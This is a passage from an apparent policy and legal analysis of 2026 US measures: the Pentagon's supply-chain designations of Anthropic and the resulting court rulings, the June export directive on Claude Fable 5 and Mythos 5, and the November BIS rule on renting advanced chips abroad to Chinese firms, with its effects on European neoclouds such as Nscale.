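The government soon retreated from this position. It told the court in California that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). They could also use it under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system. Notes on a hearing published by Lawfare record a government lawyer telling Judge Rita Lin that the general ban was no longer part of the case. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no authority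 to impose it.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. Lin provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The administration's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, the administration had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use by the military.

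On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under section 4713 and upheld the designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The judges also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

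Much of the disagreement was over what "manipulate" means. The law describes a supply chain risk as the danger that someone might sabotage a system, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and that manipulating a product can mean controlling how it works. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that this reading treated the open enforcement of a contract as a security threat.

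CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, sides with the dissent in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members have an interest in setting their own terms. CCIA's concern also applies to European cloud companies that want US military business. Most cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer for prohibited uses. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat a provider's willingness to enforce such a clause as a supply chain risk, even if the provider had announced the restriction in advance.

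The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Lin's decision was still in effect after the D.C. Circuit ruled, so Anthropic is free of one designation and subject to the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending on November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably grant the petition, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

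### The June 2026 export controls

A different department imposed the export controls on Anthropic as a separate measure. On June 12, 2026, the government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

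US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available, and the directive did not restrict chips or data centers.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had examined a demonstration and said the technique found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the model. The government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter, so the public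 can't easily judge who was right.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A European company with staff from a dozen countries would find such controls awkward to operate, and they might conflict with local employment law.

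The European Commission responded on June 14 that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the Commission was examining the consequences for European users and called the case another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) referred to an "Americans-only order", which accurately described the directive, although American customers lost access too.

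The controls no longer apply. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on June 30 that it no longer needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either family of models, including deemed exports to foreigners. In return, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government and work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). Fable 5 began to return on July 1.

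The restrictions lasted 18 days. Nothing in Lutnick's letter prevents the department from issuing a similar directive for another model, and a company that receives one may have no time to prepare.

### What a European host of Anthropic would have to do

A Finnish neocloud that rented GB300 racks to Anthropic would not need a license from BIS, because Anthropic is an American company and is not on the Entity List. Nvidia could deliver the racks as usual. The Pentagon's remaining designation of Anthropic concerns military procurement and does not forbid a commercial landlord from renting to the company.

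Mayer Brown (2026) warned in March that Pentagon contractors might be told not to use Anthropic's products on covered contracts. A neocloud with such contracts would have to keep Claude out of that work but could still rent chips to Anthropic for other purposes. The government gave its clearest assurances on this point while defending the designation that Lin later struck down. Section 4713 also covers government purchases, so the same distinction should hold, but a cautious operator would ask for written confirmation.

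A directive like the one in June would force Anthropic to stop offering the affected models at the site, although it could use the racks for its other models. It might also have to delete the affected models from the servers if Finnish technicians could access the files. The neocloud would normally still collect its rent.

Its lenders might worry more about Anthropic's income. The court in California found that the company would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, partly because some agencies had indicated they would end their contracts. A European neocloud that depends on one American tenant is therefore exposed to that tenant's disputes with the US government, even when no rule applies to the neocloud.

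### Whether such measures move computing abroad

Moving its computing to Europe would not have helped Anthropic after the June order. The directive applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so the same restrictions would have applied to a server in Finland as to one in Virginia, and Anthropic would have needed permission to send Fable 5 to a new foreign site. Controls of this kind give developers more reason to keep their newest models in the United States, with American staff.

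The limited evidence on Anthropic's own choices supports this. In August 2026, after both disputes had begun, it agreed to rent the capacity that Nscale is developing in West Virginia. This is one contract, and it may have had little to do with export law, but it is hard to reconcile with a retreat from the United States. There are no reported cases of an American developer moving computing to Europe because of the designation or the June controls.

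European customers have a better reason to change their plans, since a bank that lost Fable 5 without warning might want a second model from a developer outside US jurisdiction. Renting Nvidia chips in Europe would not protect the bank if it still ran an American model on them. The Commission's call for technological sovereignty could increase demand for European models and, through them, for European data centers. So far this is a political argument, and no effect on demand has been measured.

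ByteDance's cluster in Norway is much better evidence that US rules can change where computing takes place, but it resulted from restrictions on Chinese companies. Zhipu had a similar incentive to look abroad as long as the rules did not cover renting.

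## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required data centers outside the United States to get a license to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Zhipu and other Chinese AI companies can therefore rent computing abroad much less freely. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to five more countries, tightens the checks on chip designers and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

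BIS issued the 132-page rule as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment on it. Johnson reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The new restrictions depend on where the customer is based, so they apply even to data centers in Norway or Japan, although Johnson describes them as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

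### What triggers the license requirement

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers chips in 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers in 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology.

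The party that makes the transaction needs the license. If Dell ships GB300 racks to a neocloud near Narvik and knows that the neocloud will rent 300 of the chips to a Chinese company, Dell needs a license for the delivery. If Dell has no reason to expect a Chinese tenant, it can ship without a license, but the neocloud will need one if it later rents the chips to a Chinese company. Dell can't protect itself by not asking about tenants, because BIS can infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. Server makers will probably want a written statement about tenants before they deliver.

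BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers for any ownership or control from a D:5 country or Macau, even if it is partial or indirect. This check is broader than the license requirement. For example, a Chinese group that owns 20% of a Finnish game studio is probably not the studio's ultimate parent, in which case the studio can rent as many chips as it likes. But the neocloud has to know about the 20% stake to reach that conclusion.

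Read literally, the requirement depends on how the whole data center is used. Once a site supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, a new rack for that site could need a license even if the rack is for Microsoft. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese and other D:5 companies from the rest. A neocloud with one Chinese tenant and a much larger American one might find a separate building worth the cost.

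### Direct and indirect access

BIS controls "direct or indirect access" to computing power "to or for" the companies concerned. A neocloud therefore can't avoid the rule by renting 500 B300s to a Dutch reseller if it knows the reseller will give a Chinese company access to them. The word "for" also seems to cover a European contractor that trains a model for a Chinese client and delivers only the finished model.

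Being based outside China doesn't exempt a customer from the rule if its ultimate parent is in China. This applies to Spring, the Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that rented Nscale's chips in Glomfjord, and would apply to a ByteDance subsidiary in Dublin.

This test is harder to apply to hundreds of small customers than to one large tenant. A neocloud that rents by the hour would have to find out who owns each customer and keep a running total of the chips that Chinese-owned customers are using. BIS refers to "companies" in one description of the control and to "an entity" in another, so the limit could apply to all Chinese customers combined or to each one separately. A cautious operator would assume that two unrelated Chinese tenants with 150 B300s each are over the limit together, although neither would be alone.

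### The limit in chips and racks

A B300 in a GB300 rack has a TPP of about 60,000, so the limit allows:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

That is two full racks and 56 of the 72 chips in a third. Three full racks have a combined TPP of about 12.96 million and need a license. In ordinary eight-chip servers, where the B300 runs slightly slower and has a TPP of about 56,000, the limit is 214 chips, which allows 26 full servers.

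Nscale's contract with ByteDance was far larger. Its 2,304 B200s have an aggregate TPP of about 83 million, or seven times the limit. Without a license, ByteDance could keep 333 of those chips, about one in seven. The same number of chips gives very different results in other generations:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips allowed without a license | 2,304 chips as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
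| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 0.96 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 3 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 6.9 |
| B300 | 56,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 214 | 10.8 to 11.5 |
| Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 60 to 85 | 27 to 38 |

An order of 2,304 A100s would have been just under the limit, but the same number of Rubins could be almost 40 times the limit. A single rack of 72 Rubins has a TPP of either 10.1 million, which is under the limit, or 14.4 million, which is over it, depending on which of Nvidia's two performance figures counts as dense. A neocloud that wants to rent one such rack to a Chinese company can't tell whether it needs a license until BIS or Nvidia clarifies which figure to use.

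Newer chips are faster, so the permitted amount of computing falls more slowly than the number of chips, but it still falls for some tasks. For example, in 8-bit arithmetic, 200 B300s provide at most two thirds of the performance of 333 B200s, because the B300's TPP reflects its 4-bit speed.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. A cluster just under the limit could have done the same training in about 2.7 times as long. By comparison, one of the largest clusters, the 52,000 GB300s that Nscale plans for Microsoft at Narvik, would have a combined TPP 260 times the limit. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough unlicensed computing abroad to train small models, adapt existing ones or run a modest product, but far too little at any one site to compete at the frontier.

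TPP measures speed, so the limit also does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 200 B300s for a year gets five times as much computing as one that rents 2,000 for a week, but only the second rental exceeds the limit.

### Linked data centers

A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 190 B300s at each of ten sites. To make this harder, BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose network lets them divide work, pool their hardware and keep copies of the same data, so they in effect operate as one. The connection can be purely digital.

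ByteDance, for example, uses Nscale sites in both Norway and Iceland. If the sites run as one system and move jobs between them, the chips available to ByteDance in both countries count toward a single limit. If each site runs its own jobs and stores its own data, each probably has its own limit.

Common ownership or an ordinary internet connection alone doesn't appear to link two data centers. But a cloud company that lets customers move work between cities probably has linked sites under this definition. Neoclouds that rent out whole clusters one site at a time may be less affected. The definition leaves open how much sharing makes sites linked, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to consider commenting on.

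### Changes of use and equipment with little US content

The license requirement can also arise years after delivery, because BIS treats switching chips to a restricted use as a new transfer even if the chips stay where they are. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point. A lender that takes over a bankrupt neocloud's racks and rents them to a Chinese company can need a license even though it had no part in the original purchase.

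A takeover of a tenant could have the same effect. Suppose a Swedish robotics company rents 1,000 B300s in Finland and a Chinese group buys it. The data center would then be supplying a company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The operator would need to learn of the sale in time to apply for a license, so it has reason to require tenants to report any change of ownership.

Operators also can't rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made goods from US controls if controlled American parts make up no more than a set share of their value, typically 25%. According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 applies to covered US-origin items even when they are inside a foreign-made product. A French company that builds a supercomputer mostly from European parts still needs to check its tenants if the machine contains controlled chips.

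### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose products or videos for their users. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

ByteDance could benefit more than most companies. Without a license, it could use 2,000 B200s in Norway to choose videos for TikTok users, but it would need one to run its AI assistant Dola or its coding tool Trae on them. It could switch between these uses by loading different software. The neocloud would see no change in the chips or the tenant, and roughly the same power draw.

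A neocloud that relies on the exemption therefore needs some evidence of what its tenant is doing. It could put a restriction in the contract, ask for regular declarations or insist on technical monitoring, as Nscale's lenders did for the chips at Glomfjord. Monitoring provides the most convincing evidence, but tenants may object because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. A declaration costs less but is reliable only if the tenant is honest.

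### Five more countries

Under the second main part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

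The exemption for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The supplier of an American cloud company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, therefore has to file reports, while a British or Dutch neocloud nearby has to wait for a license and may lose customers in the meantime.

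The exemption concerns only the destination. If the American company rents 300 B300s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, the end-use control still applies.

BIS has not shown why it chose these five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule contains no country-by-country evidence of diversion, and raises the question of how much new licenses would help compared with better enforcement of the old rules. There is public evidence of a problem in two of the countries. Singapore's government has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on from there. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.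 There is much less public evidence about Brazil, which faces the same requirement.

### Deliveries to the EU, Britain and Norway

An ordinary delivery of GB300 racks to Germany, Portugal, Britain or Norway needs no license under the new rule if the buyer passes the headquarters test and is not on the Entity List, and the data center stays within the limit on computing for Chinese and other D:5 companies. There is no quota, and a European buyer does not have to send BIS monthly reports.

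The results for some typical transactions look like this:

| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian neocloud buys racks for Narvik and rents them to Microsoft | No |
| The neocloud rents 200 GB300-class chips to a Chinese company, its only D:5 customer | No |
| It rents 300 of them to the same company to train a language model | Yes |
| It rents 300 of them to the company only for a shopping site's recommendations | No |
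| A British neocloud builds a data center in Malaysia for local customers | Yes |
| An American cloud company does the same | No, but the supplier must report |
| The American company rents 300 of its chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Yes |

European operators may still be at a disadvantage to data centers inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS describes its targets as "overseas data centers". Nvidia does not export racks when it delivers them to a site in Texas, so the section's wording does not stop an American operator from renting them to ByteDance, although other US controls might. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. If BIS's main concern is what Chinese companies do with American chips, it makes little sense to require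 a license in Narvik and none in Texas, although the American government can inspect a site in Texas much more easily.

### Chip designers

The third part of the rule concerns chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which must presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is a controlled data center chip. BIS has removed some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a license requirement. Some of the changes depend on where the designer's ultimate parent company is based.

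Security experts had been asking for tighter checks. In May 2026, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that BIS's guidance on the headquarters test had left a separate gap: TSMC and other factories no longer had to check closely enough whether they were making chips for Chinese shell companies (Quartz, 2026). The November rule at least limits such companies' options if they are based in Malaysia or Singapore. It changes little for a start-up in Munich unless its parent company is in one of the affected countries.

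### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the November rule, a year and a half after announcing that it would not enforce it. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement, the country quotas and several related license exceptions. BIS also deleted 4E091, the control-list code that the Biden administration had created for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

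Until November 19, the regulations formally required a license to send a GB300 rack to Norway or Germany unless the delivery qualified for an exception. Companies from the favored group could use an exception if they met conditions such as the certificate about resale and rental, but a Polish company building in Germany could not. Buyers depended on BIS's promise not to enforce these requirements. With the repeal, the regulations now allow an ordinary delivery without a license or an exception. BIS can still change them quickly, as it did in November, but it would have to publish the change. This should make it somewhat easier for lenders to judge the legal risk of a project that will take years to repay.

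Deleting the export control code for model weights makes it easier for an American developer to run its best model in a Finnish data center. But the deletion gives developers only limited protection, because the government can also control models by directive, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a license exception for chip manufacturing. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which gives BIS jurisdiction over chips shipped from Taiwan to Norway. The Trump administration dropped the quotas that European governments had objected to and kept the part it needed for the new control.

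### The timetable and existing contracts

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Existing suppliers of Chinese and other D:5 companies must have a license |

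The December date comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, via a summary of its findings in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The exemption for shipments under way is conditional and lasted only about a month, so it is little help to buyers whose racks were still on order.

The February deadline applies to data centers that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from the D:5 countries or Macau before the rule appeared. To continue, they must "obtain" a license within the 90 days. Applying in that time may not be enough, so even an operator that files early could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. BIS reviews the applications case by case, without a presumption for or against approval.

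It is unclear what BIS could do to an operator that continues an old contract. BIS has a clear legal basis for regulating new deliveries, because chips cross a border or change hands. But if a cluster has served the same Chinese tenant for the same purpose since 2025, nobody has moved the chips or changed their use. BIS says operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". A neocloud might be willing to fight BIS in court over its old chips, but it can't grow if BIS stops it from getting new ones.

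There is also a dispute about whether these rentals were lawful before the rule. Wiley argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that US export controls did not bar them before November 2026, citing BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014. The firm reads the new rule as narrowing that position considerably but not abandoning it, so a small rental to a Chinese company should still be outside the controls. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments.

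If BIS could treat an old rental as a violation, the operator could face a penalty for business that the agency's opinions had seemed to allow. An operator with an ordinary commercial tenant would have a good defense. An operator would have a weaker one if it knew that the tenant was training military AI, which BIS had warned about in May 2025, or if the tenant controlled the hardware so completely that the rental amounted to a sale, which the headquarters test already covered.

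### Who wrote the rule

BIS usually writes the export regulations itself, but according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the president's National Security Council wrote this rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan's report, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

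Shortly before, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was finalizing the rule. The article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. This seems to differ from the other account, but the two are compatible if Commerce prepared the rule for publication after others had decided its contents. The administration has not published a fuller explanation.

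The two departments already disagreed openly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. On the day BIS filed the rule, Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed those restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reports. Trump left for Asia the same day and expected to meet Xi Jinping there.

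This matters to a neocloud because the rule leaves BIS to decide what a linked data center is, how much evidence a recommender system needs and which Chinese tenants to approve. If Treasury and the National Security Council want a stricter policy than Commerce does, BIS's staff may hesitate to give clear answers or approve licenses quickly. Trade talks with China could also influence their decisions, as they probably did with the suspended affiliates rule.

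### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the control is that it is, as BIS says, "a logical extension" of its existing controls. Before November, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Oslo could freely rent 300 B300s that BIS would probably not have let it buy. A company that wants to train a model benefits about as much from renting chips as from buying them. BIS says that models trained or run on such clusters could help foreign armies and intelligence services develop weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation.

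The rule has support in Congress, where the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close "dangerous export control loopholes" and protect the American lead in AI. His statement doesn't cover what the rule will cost cloud companies or how BIS will enforce it.

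How much the rule slows Chinese developers depends on what other chips they can get. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is nearly three times the power Nscale plans for all its data centers at Narvik. If the estimate is right, some Chinese companies have a large supply at home that a rule on foreign rentals doesn't cover. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may do more of their training in China and use foreign data centers to run the finished models. The rule would then make training more expensive and less convenient for them without stopping it. Even with smuggled chips available, the rule would still affect a company that loses its foreign cluster, because it would have to compete for the limited number of chips in China.

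Enforcement is a more serious weakness. The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to investigate even one company suspected of moving physical goods. The Commerce and Justice Departments say Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites. In November 2026, the two departments were still promising to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

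A rental leaves investigators even less evidence, because there is no shipment or customs form, and a location check would only confirm that the chip is still in Norway. BIS will depend largely on what operators know and record about their own customers. Most of the rule's burden will therefore fall on honest neoclouds, since a dishonest one can hide a Chinese tenant behind a reseller and may never be asked about it.

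### Pressure on host countries

BIS is trying to make up for its limited reach by pressuring foreign governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. As possible responses, it mentions import restrictions, new license requirements, and downgrading a country's status in the US export control system. A downgrade could affect trade in many goods unrelated to AI.

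Malaysia's trade ministry had already said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". A government can more easily promise this about smuggling, which often involves false declarations that are also illegal under local law. Renting a cluster to a Chinese company isn't generally a crime in Norway or Finland, so if a Norwegian neocloud did so without a US license, the Norwegian police might have no local law to enforce. It is unclear whether BIS would then say that Norway was tolerating evasion, or would act only against a government that protected the company.

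The rule names no European country as a diversion risk. But if BIS added Norway to the five countries for which it now requires licenses, the change would hurt neoclouds that had followed the rules as well as the one that had broken them. Nscale, a British company, would need a license for every new rack it ordered for Narvik. An American cloud company could keep bringing in its own chips as long as its suppliers sent BIS monthly reports.

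## November and December 2026: what changed for cloud operators

Within a week after the remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026, banks had paused loans for Asian data centers with Chinese tenants, and operators there were offering their chips to American customers instead. In Europe, the clearest effect was on Nscale, which had 90 days to get a license for its first large customer.

### Nscale's license and its stock market listing

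Nscale needs a US license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. Faisal writes that the company declined to comment because it was preparing to sell shares. By early December, neither Nscale nor BIS had announced an application or a decision.

One customer, probably ByteDance, provided 52% of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Nscale expects that share to fall below 20% this year. If the customer kept paying at the first-half rate, it would pay about $146 million over the year, so Nscale would need total 2026 revenue of more than $730 million. It had $307.5 million after nine months, which means it would need more than $420 million in the fourth quarter. The forecast is more plausible if it refers to the customer's share at the end of the year.

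Nscale's loans are a more immediate problem. *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that Macquarie has lent $332 million for Nscale's work with ByteDance, up from the original $105 million. The loan equals about 6% of Nscale's debt at the end of September. Macquarie can demand early repayment if the rule forces Nscale and ByteDance to stop working together. Nscale would then have to repay the loan just as it lost the rent meant to cover it. Nscale says it has enough cash to keep operating and is confident it could find other customers.

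Nscale's Chinese customers include Tencent as well as ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* describes deals at different stages with both companies and others. Tencent plans to rent about 6,000 GB300s at an Indonesian site, with a combined TPP of about 360 million, 30 times the limit. Because Nscale is British, it would need one license to bring the chips into Indonesia and another to rent them to Tencent. Even so, the roughly $3 billion in agreements is less than 3% of the value of the contracts Nscale had reported by November.

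Nscale had planned to list its shares in the United States in 2026, at a valuation of up to $35 billion. The plan was in trouble before the rule. In early November, Lee (2026) reported in *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to rent more capacity in Texas. Some investors thought $16 billion to $19 billion was a more reasonable valuation, and Nscale was already considering a delay until 2027. It has since postponed the listing, and 中财网 gives market volatility as the reason. The license was therefore probably not the main cause, but it gives investors another reason to wait until February.

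### Moonshot's cancelled rental

In the same week, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million chip rental. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company had planned to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. At late November's rental price of $7.19 an hour, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for one year or 800 for three. Both numbers are well above the 200 that a data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license.

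Moonshot had also been looking for chips in Europe. On November 6, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the search as a way to use a gap in US law. BIS closed most of that gap ten days later. A neocloud in Norway would now also need a license to rent Moonshot that many chips.

Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba is using more chips of its own design, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million*. If Chinese companies learn to manage without rented Nvidia chips, some may not return to European neoclouds even if BIS starts granting licenses.

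### Falling rental prices and spare capacity in Asia

The rent for a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and November 24, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, according to an index run by Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for AI computing (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier. For a GB300 rack rented out around the clock, the fall reduces the rent from about $4.9 million a year to $4.5 million.

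The rule can't explain the whole decline, because BIS did not publish it until November 16, more than halfway through the period. Nvidia had reportedly begun limiting its customers' Chinese business by November 3, and investors were worried about AI spending in general. But Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, describes a direct link. He says neoclouds in Asia that served Tencent and other Chinese companies have excess capacity and are "trying to broker it into the US" and Western Europe. Jain did not name any sellers or buyers, and his company would earn money from such trades. His account is good evidence that operators are looking for Western tenants, but not that they have found many.

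Since the rule took effect, owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. Meanwhile, buyers wait 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 servers and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s. The surplus and the shortage exist together because the spare chips are in the wrong places or belong to companies that have lost their tenants.

The grey-market price of a B300 server in Shenzhen has reached $3.4 million. If the server has the usual eight chips, that is $425,000 per chip, more than nine times what Macquarie lent Nscale for each B200 at Glomfjord. A European neocloud selling spare chips should therefore be suspicious of a dealer who offers far more than the normal price.

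Banks have also become more careful. Four loans worth $7.8 billion, for Asian projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Reportedly, none of the borrowers has lost its loan altogether. Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier of Megaspeed, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). European borrowers may soon see similar clauses, since a lender to a Norwegian neocloud faces the same risk if a Chinese tenant has to leave.

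### What Nvidia and its sellers reportedly demand

Neoclouds also have to satisfy the companies that sell them chips. In August 2026, well before the rule, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* described a report that Nvidia had told cloud companies to lease its chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied having paused the program.

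On November 3, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia wanted cloud companies to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that Nvidia's sales staff told the company's customers about the requirement, apparently without putting it in an official document. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) adds that it covers all of Nvidia's customers, not only those in Asia, so European neoclouds have to meet it too.

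Some sellers went further after the rule took effect. CNBC reported on November 26, citing two people familiar with the matter, that these sellers had told neoclouds they would not supply chips if the neoclouds would rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) notes that this condition is stricter than Nvidia's own limit.

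Nvidia now reportedly asks neoclouds for a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. It can also reportedly reclaim the chips if the data center is late. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, takes this from a report in The Information. It is unclear whether Nvidia could take back delivered chips or only give a late neocloud's place in the queue to someone else. Even losing a place in the queue would matter in Europe, where Nscale's expansion at Glomfjord was six months behind schedule in October.

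Export controls are a plausible reason for these demands, because a seller may need a license if it knows about a large Chinese tenant. With a customer list, Nvidia can refuse a risky order before shipping it. But the list also makes it harder for Nvidia to claim that it didn't know about a tenant.

Nvidia has commercial reasons as well. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. If Nvidia knows who will pay for the capacity, it can avoid sending scarce chips to buildings that may stand empty. Nvidia has also put more than $170 billion of its own money at risk for neoclouds, according to an estimate by The Information that Dina (2026) cites in *Huang*.

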